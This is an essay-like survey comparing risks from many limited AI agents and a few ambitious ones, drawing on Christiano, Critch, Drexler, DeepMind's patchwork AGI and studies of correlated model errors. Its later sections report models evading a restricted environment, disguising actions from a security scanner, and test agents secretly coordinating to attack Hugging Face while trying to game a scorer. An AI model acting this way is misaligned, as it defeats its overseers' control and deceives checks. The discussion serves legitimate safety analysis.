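Writers on AI safety have considered what might follow if AI replaced most of the people in this system. An early sketch, Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), imagines automated companies that gather resources to gather more, like players in a strategy game. The post calls the idea weird and says it "probably went too far". Three later accounts give more detailed reasons for concern.

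#### Christiano on measurable goals and influence

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two kinds of failure. In the first, which he sums up as "you get what you measure", AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly but helps less with goals they can't. For example, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and a person's reported satisfaction is easier to measure than whether they live well.

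Limiting a task does little to stop an agent from meeting its target in a way that defeats the purpose. A police force could tell an agent to cut reported burglaries by a tenth within a year, and the agent could succeed by making burglaries harder to report. Christiano expects similar problems in companies, investment and law-making at once. People would get richer for a while, and there might be no clear moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

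Christiano agrees that people could go on using imperfect measures and replacing the worst ones for some time, as they always have. He thinks this would fail once the economy became too complicated for people to understand, because they would then need AI to repair the measures and would have to judge that AI by some other measure. Whether he is right depends on how well people can check advice they could not have worked out themselves. He also concedes that people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

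The second failure involves systems that seek influence. Developers train AI by keeping whatever scores well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because doing its job is a good way to get more responsibility. Such systems might do useful work for years. During a war or a serious cyberattack, some might decide they no longer benefit from cooperating. Failures could then spread from one system to another faster than people could recover.

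Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. The best reason he gives for optimism is that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly what people want before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence by behaving well. He replies that if a sophisticated system understands its goal imperfectly, seeking influence a little more could improve its score as much as understanding the goal better would. Readers complained that the post gives few concrete details, which makes both arguments hard to test.

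Christiano's argument applies both to a single computer program and to an economy of many interacting agents. Dividing work could help if it made the parts easier for people to understand, but he thinks that once influence-seeking systems exist, a complicated economy gives them more opportunities. Tomašev and colleagues make a related point when they compare groups of limited AI agents to corporations, whose motives may differ from those of their members.

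#### Critch on production without people

In 2021, Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described a scenario he called a "production web". Companies give AI tools more and more of their management because doing so lets them work faster and charge less. Eventually, automated companies mine, manufacture and transport goods mostly for one another, and the network can sustain itself without human workers or customers. Each company's goal may look ordinary, but together the companies gradually use up things that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

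Critch's central claim is that the outcome hardly depends on any particular company or AI system. If one company withdraws, another takes over its role, much as surviving firms replace failed ones in Alchian's account. On this view, making one system safe would not change the overall outcome.

The best reply is that the companies would still have owners, who need drinking water too. AI systems that did what their owners wanted would warn them long before the water ran out. For the web to harm everyone, the owners would have to lose control of their companies or fail to agree on limits. Critch's story relies mainly on the failure to agree, since an owner who slows down alone loses customers and saves almost no water. Governments have sometimes solved such problems by holding all competitors to the same rule, such as a limit on pollution. To do that here, regulators would have to understand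 an automated industry and act before it becomes too powerful to restrain.

#### Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended the argument beyond companies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies have needed workers and customers. If AI did most of this work, these institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

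The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that earned most of their money from other automated companies could spend some of it lobbying for weaker laws, which could let them rely on people even less. Strikes against an unfair law would have less effect if nobody needed the strikers' work.

However, people can keep power without being useful as workers. Pensioners own property and vote, and governments pay close attention to them. Norway earns a lot from oil and remains a democracy, so a government can depend less on taxing wages without neglecting its citizens. If AI systems faithfully carried out the wishes of owners and voters, people might keep control of an economy in which few of them worked.

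But both examples come from societies where people still do most of the governing. Norway had a working democracy before it found oil, and its police, judges and soldiers are human. A pensioner's vote counts because officials carry out the result. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what would happen if AI did those jobs too, which no country has tried yet.

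## Building general capability from limited AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could become generally capable as a large collection of limited services, much as companies combine the limited work of many people. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. Researchers studying very advanced AI had mostly imagined a single agent that can do any task and keeps rewriting itself to become more capable.

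Each service does a bounded task. Drexler's main example is translation, where a system takes in one text, returns another, and is then finished. Knowing more history or chemistry would make it a better translator without giving it anything else to do. A service can therefore have very broad knowledge and still do a narrow task.

No fixed list of services could cover every task, so the proposal depends on services that develop other services. Drexler's January 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, present the reasoning as a series of questions. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate, so AI can gradually take over the work of making AI. When no existing service can do a job someone wants done, other services work out what the person wants, then design, build and test a new one, which gives the collection as a whole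 its general capability.

The collection also needs a way to match requests with services. Drexler suggests describing both as lists of numbers, so that similar ones point in similar directions. A common measure of similarity between two lists, a and b, is

(a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the first number stands for translation and the second for law. A request to translate a contract is (1, 1), a general translator is (1, 0) and a contract checker is (0, 1). Both services score 0.71. If the system requires 0.9, it passes the request to a development service, which might build a legal translator at (1, 0.8). That one scores 0.99, and the next contract goes straight to it. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, which they learn from data.

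### A design project, step by step

Drexler describes how such a system could handle engineering design. Suppose a hospital wants a ventilator light enough to carry on a motorcycle.

1. One service talks with the doctors and turns their words and sketches into a rough description.
2. Another turns the description into a specification, with limits on weight, price and battery life. It goes back to the doctors if these conflict.
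3. Design services propose ventilators, and others simulate and score them. This repeats many times, drawing on a library of earlier designs.
4. No existing service can simulate a new type of valve, so a development service builds and tests one that can.
5. Separate services look for faults and compare rival designs. The doctors choose one, and a regulator decides whether anyone may use it.
6. Reports from ambulance crews help developers improve the design services.

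No service in this list is responsible for getting the ventilator into use. Drexler contrasts this arrangement with a thought experiment by Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of very different tasks, such as running experiments, modelling cells and allocating money, and that developers would have little reason to train one system to do them all. The law already requires people to approve trials on patients, so he treats human oversight as part of the work.

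### Why Drexler thought services would be enough

Drexler's first argument is nearly true by definition. If a collection of AI services includes services that develop and coordinate other services, then some combination of them can do anything a general agent can. The argument doesn't show that the combination would be as fast, cheap or good as the agent.

His second argument, from the division of labour, does address performance. Knowing organic chemistry is little help in managing customers, so separate systems can learn the two in parallel. He cites a translation program by Shazeer and colleagues in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks developed specialities that no one had assigned. But they were all parts of one program, so this is better evidence that specialisation helps inside a system than that companies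 should keep their systems separate.

Drexler also expected services to be safer. An agent with a bounded task usually gains nothing from extra resources. Developers who select for speed and low cost will tend to remove any activity that doesn't help with the task. Developers can also test each part before using it, control what information it receives, and have independent services check its work.

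They can also choose how to score it. Suppose a plan would earn a client £10 million, and the client has a 50 per cent chance of accepting an honest description and an 80 per cent chance of accepting a misleading one. An adviser scored on what the client actually earns has an expected score of £5 million if it is honest and £8 million if it is misleading. An adviser scored on what the plan would earn *if accepted* gets £10 million either way, so it gains nothing by misleading the client. Drexler warns that competition could undo this, because companies may attract more customers with appealing advice than with good advice.

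He saw "no bright line" between services and dangerous agents, and thought someone would probably build a general agent unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that by then people would have very capable services to help contain it.

### Would people stay in charge?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that systems that act for themselves will outcompete systems that only advise, partly because they are faster. If a person accounts for half the time it takes to make a trading decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process.

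People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", humans played with help from chess programs. At first they chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders, but later they mainly picked from the moves it suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

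Drexler argued that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options and leave the choice to them. Advanced chess, in which people play with a program's help, is a problem for this argument, because the players had that choice and eventually made the play worse. But everyone in a chess game agrees on what counts as winning. A hospital choosing between a cheaper ventilator and a quieter one has to decide which quality matters more to it, and its staff can help decide that even if they are much worse than the program at engineering. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger for decisions about aims than for decisions about methods.

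Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn and think. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a problem. It can also choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a system that cannot act. *45 Thoughts About Agents* similarly argues that any intelligence can do more by exploring a problem step by step than by going straight to an answer.

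Gwern was criticising Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", which would only display information, as Google Maps does. Drexler's services can include agents, as long as their tasks are bounded, so they can have most of the advantages Gwern describes. One of Gwern's examples is a medical trial whose organisers check results as they arrive and decide when to stop. Such a trial often ends after a fraction of the usual number of patients. It involves more choices than a trial of fixed size, but it uses fewer resources and still has a clear end.

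### Would the services stay separate?

Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), doubts that many complex tasks can be split up. To write his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He adds that people use the same mental abilities for most of their work, so if many services need those abilities, it may be more efficient to build one system that has them and picks up new tasks quickly.

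Rohin Shah reached a similar conclusion in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing power, but thought a single general agent would outperform them once someone could build it. In image recognition and language processing, researchers had got better results by training one system on the whole task than by designing the parts separately. Drexler replies that training a system on the whole task of translation still produces a translator. This answers the objection for any one task, but it doesn't explain why separate systems for translation and law would be better than one system trained on both.

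Even if the services stayed separate, something would have to combine them. Ngo argues that a service able to combine them for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out long plans. If this coordinator had its own goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether the divided version could compete with an undivided one.

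In the discussion below Shah's post, Wei Dai asked what would stop a bounded planning service from producing a plan to cure cancer that killed everyone. Shah replied that the harmful steps would be in the plan, where people could find them more easily than inside the planner, though he could not fully explain why this made the problem easier. Wei Dai pointed out that someone in a hurry might skip the step where people read the plan. For example, the ventilator project would be much less safe if the chosen design went straight to an automated factory.

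Ngo also expects companies to remove people who no longer improve on AI advice, including chief executives. A company might then give the combined system an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

### Clicks and vaguer goals

Even if services stay limited, they could serve some goals much better than others. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) applies Christiano's concern about measurable goals to Drexler's proposal. A service can learn to increase a website's clicks because each click is a clear signal, but it has no such signal for "provide real value to users". Better services might therefore help companies compete for attention more than they improve what people read.

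Drexler does not discuss this directly, but parts of the report are relevant. Nobody has formally defined a good translation, yet AI systems learned to translate from examples. He thinks AI systems could also learn what people approve of from books, films, laws and news, and use this to reject plans that most people would hate. This would help more with obvious harms than with a website that users enjoy and later regret visiting, because they approve of the website at the time. Drexler lists addictive services among the main risks and says that limiting them may raise intractable questions of values and policy.

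### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept much of Drexler's description but see it as a warning. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, artificial general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Drexler expected people to build such a system deliberately, whereas Tomašev and colleagues worry most about one that forms without a plan.

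They expect a network because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, and businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Even if the general model's price fell a lot, a specialist might still be slightly cheaper. Agents also differ in their tools and in the procedures their developers build around them, which can make them better at one kind of work and worse at others.

An orchestrator can coordinate these specialists. In the paper's example, one agent takes on a financial report. It has a second agent search for news and company filings, a third extract the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth write code to analyse the trends, then combines the results. Agents could also find one another in a directory and buy skills in a market, without a central orchestrator. Shared communication standards make both arrangements easier. The network might also hire people for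 narrow jobs, such as physical work, while setting the objectives itself.

General capability could arrive unnoticed as limited agents are combined. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 100 kinds of task and a system counts as general if it can do 95. If ten agents can each do a random 30, together they can do about 97 on average.

| System | Kinds of task it completes |
|---|---|
| One agent | 30 |
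| Ten different agents; the orchestrator finds a suitable one half the time | 49 |
| Ten different agents; the orchestrator finds a suitable one 98% of the time | 95 |
| Ten copies of one agent | 30 |

A better orchestrator takes the group from 49 to 95 without any change to the ten agents, each of which would still score 30 if tested alone. Tomašev and colleagues think the transition could be sudden for this reason, or gradual as skills accumulate. The last row shows how much the group's result depends on the agents having different skills.

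The paper suggests several signs of general capability. The main sign is that groups of agents routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. If general capability has no clear starting point, the speed of these changes may be more informative than any threshold.

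Drexler argues that keeping abilities in separate services gives people more places to inspect and control them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that, because of this separation, safety tests of one system at a time can miss what the systems can do together, so they propose safeguards for the market in which agents meet as well as for the agents themselves. The two accounts are compatible if someone keeps track of how the services fit together. Drexler's hospital knows which services worked on its ventilator, but there may be no one who knows as much about a chain of agents that hire one another.

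### How both accounts compare with systems of 2026

Sumner and his agents divided the work of the Bun port much as Drexler described. Willison concluded that Claude Code, which runs Claude agents, now uses the result. If he is right, AI improved part of the technology that AI agents depend on, and no model had to modify itself.

But the writers, reviewers and correctors were all copies of one general-purpose model. Drexler thought different tasks would need different networks, and wrote that it was hard to imagine what "single-system generalization" across all human knowledge could mean. Language models now do much of what he considered implausible. This supports Ngo's view that one system would end up handling tasks with common requirements, though he also thought it plausible that services without general understanding would replace people in most professions first.

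General models make new services easier to create than Drexler expected, since a developer can often write instructions instead of training a new network. They also weaken two of his safeguards. An agent assigned to correct one file may have all the abilities of the agent that assigned it, so the limits have to come from its instructions, tools and permissions. Reviewers that are copies of the writer may also miss the same faults. Drexler's translation example partly anticipated this use of general models, because it combined broad knowledge with a narrow job.

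He also expected little reason to build general agents for broad tasks. By September 2026, Salesforce was offering software for agents that pursue goals over weeks. Gwern was right that companies would want systems that act, and *45 Thoughts About Agents* links the faster growth in METR's time horizons to the first models trained to act as agents. But many of the goals that agents pursue over weeks may still be bounded, so a long-running agent isn't necessarily ambitious.

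Tomašev and colleagues were right to expect groups of agents to outperform single agents on some work. Kim and colleagues' teams of agents did so at financial analysis, the example Tomašev and colleagues gave, though mainly by searching more sources at once. This is evidence that orchestration can add capability, but not yet that it turns narrow skills into general ones.

The evidence for cheap specialists is weaker. On OpenRouter, most tokens went to closed models even though similar downloadable ones were much cheaper. Both groups are mostly general models, so this doesn't test specialists directly, but it suggests that many customers don't simply buy the cheapest adequate model. The paper also describes individual agents as unable to finish long tasks, with most models' time horizons below three hours, but METR has since measured much longer horizons. As single models become more general,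 developers can find more of a group's abilities by testing one member.

Teams of copies also make the proposed signs harder to apply. One copy of Claude might have finished the Bun port alone with good notes and many months, so whether the job was beyond any single member depends on how much time the test allows. Stable clusters would also be a poor sign, because orchestrators create many subagents for one job and then discard them. The agents in the Bun port worked together for at most 11 days. An observer would have to track the orchestrators and workflows that create such teams to notice them.

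## How risk differs between many limited agents and a few ambitious ones

Suppose a company can give a year's work to one ambitious agent or to a million limited ones. The ambitious agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that costs $1 billion. Each limited agent is equally likely to fail, but its failure costs only $1,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year in both cases:

0.001 × $1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 × 0.001 × $1,000.

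The ambitious agent loses nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year in a thousand. If the limited agents fail independently, about 1,000 of them fail every year, and their total loss is almost always between $900,000 and $1.1 million.

### What a little correlation does

The standard deviation measures how far a loss typically is from its average. Let L be the loss if every agent fails, N the number of agents, p each agent's chance of failing, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' failures. Then

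standard deviation = L × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N).

The correlation is 0 if agents fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The calculation adds one term for each of the N agents and one for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents. With a million agents, the pair terms make up most of the total even when the correlation is weak.

| Agents | Correlation | Standard deviation of the yearly loss |
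|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $32 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | $32,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | $318,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | $3.2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | $32 million |

At a correlation of 0.01, the million agents are no safer by this measure than 100 independent agents that could each lose $10 million, and adding more agents hardly helps. Even this small correlation means that once one agent has failed, the chance that another will fail rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent.

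The correlation between agents' failures doesn't determine how bad the worst year is. Suppose companies A and B each have a million agents, with the same expected loss and a correlation of 0.01. At company A, about 990 agents fail in a normal year, but about once in 100,000 years a hidden fault makes all of them fail. At company B, about 11,000 agents fail together in one year out of 11, and none fail in the other years. In its worst year, company A loses $1 billion and company B loses about $11 million.

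Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a similar result for language models, that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Chen gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small number of problems, but even the low end of the 95 per cent interval, 3 per cent, is above the prediction.

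### Harms that don't add up

Some harms need only one failure. Suppose every agent knows how to make a dangerous pathogen, and one leak is enough for a disaster. The chance of at least one leak among N independent agents is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each agent independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is 0.1 per cent with one agent and practically 100 per cent with a million. Each of the million would need a leak probability of about one in a billion to match the single agent. Correlation between the agents reduces this kind of risk. If they either all leak or all keep the secret, the chance is again 0.1 per cent. Dividing the work raises the risk of a leak only if it gives more agents the secret. If only ten of the million are given it, the chance of a leak is about 1 per cent.

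Other harms begin only past a threshold. Suppose the agents process a country's payments, and backup systems can replace up to 10,000 of them. If agents failed independently, the number of failures would never exceed that limit in practice. Failures at company A would exceed it once in 100,000 years, but failures at company B would exceed it about once in 11 years, even though company B's worst loss is smaller. A single agent that ran the whole payment system and failed once in 1,000 years would interrupt payments less often than company B's million agents.

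### How alike are models' errors?

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's experiments, which showed that separately written versions of a program can fail together, although engineers had hoped they would fail independently. Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

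Models may agree on a wrong answer because it is tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by comparing each pair of models with how often the other 36 models in their study agreed on wrong answers. The pairs still showed excess agreement, averaging roughly 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing had the least structure in common as for the pairs with the most. It had almost no relationship to how much the two models' answers differed in meaning.

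Shared errors also weaken reviews by several models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small downloadable models was much lower, at about 0.07. A majority vote of the three judges was right 93.3 per cent of the time. Adding three of Google's models lowered this to 90 per cent, and then adding five small models raised it only to 91.5 per cent.

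*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but majority voting did not reliably select that answer.

Copies of one model make more similar errors than different models do. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers to questions that require a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Combining the estimates of thirty copies typically reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent. If the copies had been independent and right on average for each question,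 the error would have fallen by at least 74 per cent.

The copies had not influenced one another, but they were wrong about the same questions in the same direction. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič accounted for this, the remaining errors were almost unrelated. This matters a lot for the million agents, because most of them would be doing different jobs. Suppose two random agents face the same difficulty one time in 90, and their failures then have a correlation of 0.9. If their failures are otherwise independent, the average correlation is 0.9 ÷ 90, or 0.01. The correlations in these experiments are therefore much too high for agents whose jobs have little in common, but even a small overlap removes most of the benefit of large numbers. The experiments also measured ordinary mistakes, which may not be a good guide to rare disasters.

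Similar agents can also have different amounts at stake. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that one error in a shared model may cause different losses at different insurers, because they cover different property and make their own adjustments. It still treats reliance on a few model providers as a risk to the whole industry.

A hiring simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues shows what can happen when many agents do judge the same cases. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were presumably weak, and any competent recruiter would have rejected them. But if the models all underrate a good applicant in the same way, no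 firm will interview that person.

### Does a longer run make an agent less safe?

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something seriously harmful in each hour. The total risk is about 1 per cent whether one agent works for 100 hours or 100 agents work for one hour each. Dividing the job lowers the risk only if the hourly risk rises during a run. If the hourly risk starts at zero and grows by 1 in 10,000 with every hour worked, one long run has a 39 per cent chance of serious harm, while 100 short runs have a combined chance of 0.5 per cent.

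OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives some reasons to think the hourly risk can rise. The company's earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but one built to work alone for very long periods often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told this model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then published the results. A half-hour limit would have ended the attempt before it succeeded, unless the next agent had continued where it stopped.

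In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing but explained this in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that monitoring must cover a whole run, because steps that look acceptable separately can lead to a result nobody would approve. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training could improve this.

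OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can interrupt it. When OpenAI repeated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour. OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity, but one was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out.

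This is a developer's account of its own model, and it gives examples but not how often they occurred. The model was also unusually persistent, so run length may not have been the main cause. The account supports time limits and better monitoring, but it can't show how much risk rises with each hour.

Other research asks whether agents fail systematically or erratically. Suppose an agent should order 100 boxes. If it orders 110 every time, its error is systematic (statisticians call this bias). If it orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its error is erratic (variance). Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the erratic share of the error its incoherence:

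variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

In all the tasks and leading models tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments. The first result counts against the idea that an agent pursues a wrong goal more single-mindedly the longer it works, but it does not show that long tasks have fewer systematic errors. If bias² rose from 4 to 8 while variance rose from 4 to 24, incoherence (variance as a share of the total) would rise from 50 to 75 per cent even though bias² had doubled. An erratic action can also do serious damage if the agent has wide permissions.

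Erratic errors differ between copies, so they are less likely to affect many agents at once. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, no more than about a tenth of the error on short questions was erratic. If that share is larger on long tasks, copies may fail in the same way less often on long tasks than on short ones. Limited agents would then lose some of the advantage of being numerous. This is only a conjecture, since the two papers used different tasks.

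### Power, stopping and oversight

Risk depends on agents' goals as well as on how many agents there are and how long they work. An agent with an open-ended goal has a lasting reason to acquire resources, while one that accepts a good enough result mostly loses that reason once its task is done. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) warn that concentrating abilities in one agent can make misalignment worse. An agent that has to choose among many tools needs a more capable underlying model, which they think makes misaligned behaviour more likely.

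The best argument for using a few ambitious agents is that their operators can study each one for months. Nobody can do that for a million limited agents, and some of them will accidentally be given orders with no stopping point. If one order in 10,000 tells an agent to do as much as it can, the company running them has 100 ambitious agents and doesn't know which ones they are. Limited agents may also combine their efforts, as OpenAI's test agents did when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of one model may find it especially easy to coordinate.

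One ambitious agent is easier to find and switch off than a million limited ones spread across thousands of companies. But it has more reason to resist, and an operator may hesitate to stop it if the whole business relies on it. Stopping one limited agent interrupts only a little work, and most of them soon finish anyway. If the agents share a faulty model, however, operators may have to stop all of them at once. The developer can withdraw the model from its own service, but it can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI was able to pause its long-running model because few people had access and the company was already monitoring them.

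Spot checks suit limited tasks. If one result in 1,000 has the same fault, a reviewer who checks 3,000 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding it, whether there are a million results or a billion. The same check would almost certainly miss one disastrous result in a million. A single ambitious agent's record is longer and harder to understand, but it shows the whole sequence of actions. If 50 agents each carry out part of a harmful sequence, a monitor that follows each agent separately may not detect the harm.

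Adding reviewers or other safeguards helps less if they share blind spots. Suppose four safeguards each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If they fail independently, only one harmful action in 10,000 gets past all four. But if half of the actions each one misses are missed by all four, about one in 20 gets through. Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of defence, but they count on the layers' failures being largely uncorrelated.

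Debate among copies doesn't solve this problem. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, thirty copies of a small model debated graduate-level science questions and ended up all agreeing on the same wrong answer for 48 per cent of them. When each copy reconsidered its own answer without seeing the others', the figure was 35 per cent.

### Responsibility, misuse and control

When a single agent causes harm, it is usually clear whose agent it was, though the cause may be hard to find. A result produced by many agents may depend on so many of them, and on so many companies, that nobody seems responsible, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". Good records can make limited tasks easier to trace, because each task has a stated result and someone who ordered it. Xian and colleagues similarly say that if each agent in a medical system has a fixed place in a standard sequence,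 developers can more easily find faults and check that the system follows the rules.

An attacker who takes over an ambitious agent gains all its permissions, but one who takes over a limited agent may reach only a single customer's file, which is a strong reason to keep permissions narrow. However, an attacker who needs only one vulnerable agent has a million to try, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others. Xian and colleagues describe agent systems as much easier to manipulate than a single model, because the systems are decentralised and sensitive to defective parts. A criminal could also split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests, so that no agent has enough information to refuse.

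Who gains power depends on who runs the agents. A company that owns a million limited agents has as much control over their work as if it owned one large agent, and if they all use the same model, one update can change how they all behave. Thousands of separate owners using different models would spread that control more widely. But a government can inspect three operators much more closely than 30,000. Closer inspection helps if the government can make the operators obey, but three companies that run much of the economy might also have a lot of influence over the government.

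A company might also run one limited agent or thousands of ambitious ones, but this section compares many limited agents with a few ambitious ones. Which of these two is safer depends on the following conditions.

| Issue | Many limited agents are safer if | A few ambitious agents are safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Losses that add up | Agents rarely fail for the same reason | They have no advantage; at best the risk is equal |
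| One failure is enough for disaster | Very few agents hold the secret or permission | Dividing the work would give it to many agents |
| Harm begins past a threshold | Backups can replace any group likely to fail together | Shared faults would often overwhelm the backups |
| Length of runs | The hourly risk rises as an agent works | The hourly risk is highest when an agent starts |
| Seeking power | Each order has a real stopping point, and agents don't combine | Operators can reliably understand and contain each agent |
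| Stopping | Operators can stop some agents while others continue | One operator can stop each agent, and it can't resist |
| Oversight | Reviewers can judge each result separately | Harm builds up over many steps, and one record shows them all |
| Responsibility | Records link each result to an order and a person | One operator answers for the whole job |
| Misuse | Each agent has narrow permissions | An attacker needs only one weak agent, and operators can guard a few much better |
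| Control | Many independent owners use different models | Public authorities can inspect the few owners and make them obey |

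## What happens when limited agents act together

Agents can fail as a group even when none is faulty, because each responds to what the others do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into three kinds, depending on whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

In *miscoordination*, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. For example, two driverless cars meet at a bridge wide enough for only one. Both have learned to let the other go first, so neither crosses.

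In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two hospitals each tell an agent to buy 1,000 ventilators by Friday, paying up to £20,000 per machine. The only supplier has 1,500 and normally charges £10,000. The agents outbid each other until the price reaches £20,000, and the hospitals together pay an extra £15 million for the same 1,500 machines. Each agent did what its owner wanted. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning every agent with its owner doesn't prevent conflict between owners whose interests differ.

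In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. Two petrol stations sell 10,000 litres a day between them, and petrol costs them £1.30 a litre. At a price of £1.50, each earns £1,000 a day. A station that cut its price to £1.45 could take every customer and earn £1,500 a day, but once its rival matched the cut, each would earn only £750. If both use agents that match any cut within minutes, neither gains by cutting, and drivers keep paying £1.50. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by monitoring the market, without exchanging messages.

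These agents all had bounded tasks, and none exceeded its limits. The hospitals' spending limits even reduced the damage by stopping the bidding at £20,000. But the agents had no rule for the group, such as who crosses first or how to share scarce machines.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and gave each a single target and a single flaw to exploit. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. For the test, it had turned off some of the safeguards its products normally have, to measure the models' full ability.

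METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the research group Redwood, found that about 1,200 of these agents discovered a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

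Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test included 198 tasks, 22 per cent of its 898, that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Within about four hours, agents had found a cheat that worked for every task. They didn't rely on it, because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. They spent days trying to fool this check, although METR understands that OpenAI didn't have one.

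The attack grew out of this effort. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, lists learning about the scorer as the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning, ahead of others such as finding solutions to particular tasks. OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as looking for solutions. In both accounts, the agents attacked in order to pass the test.

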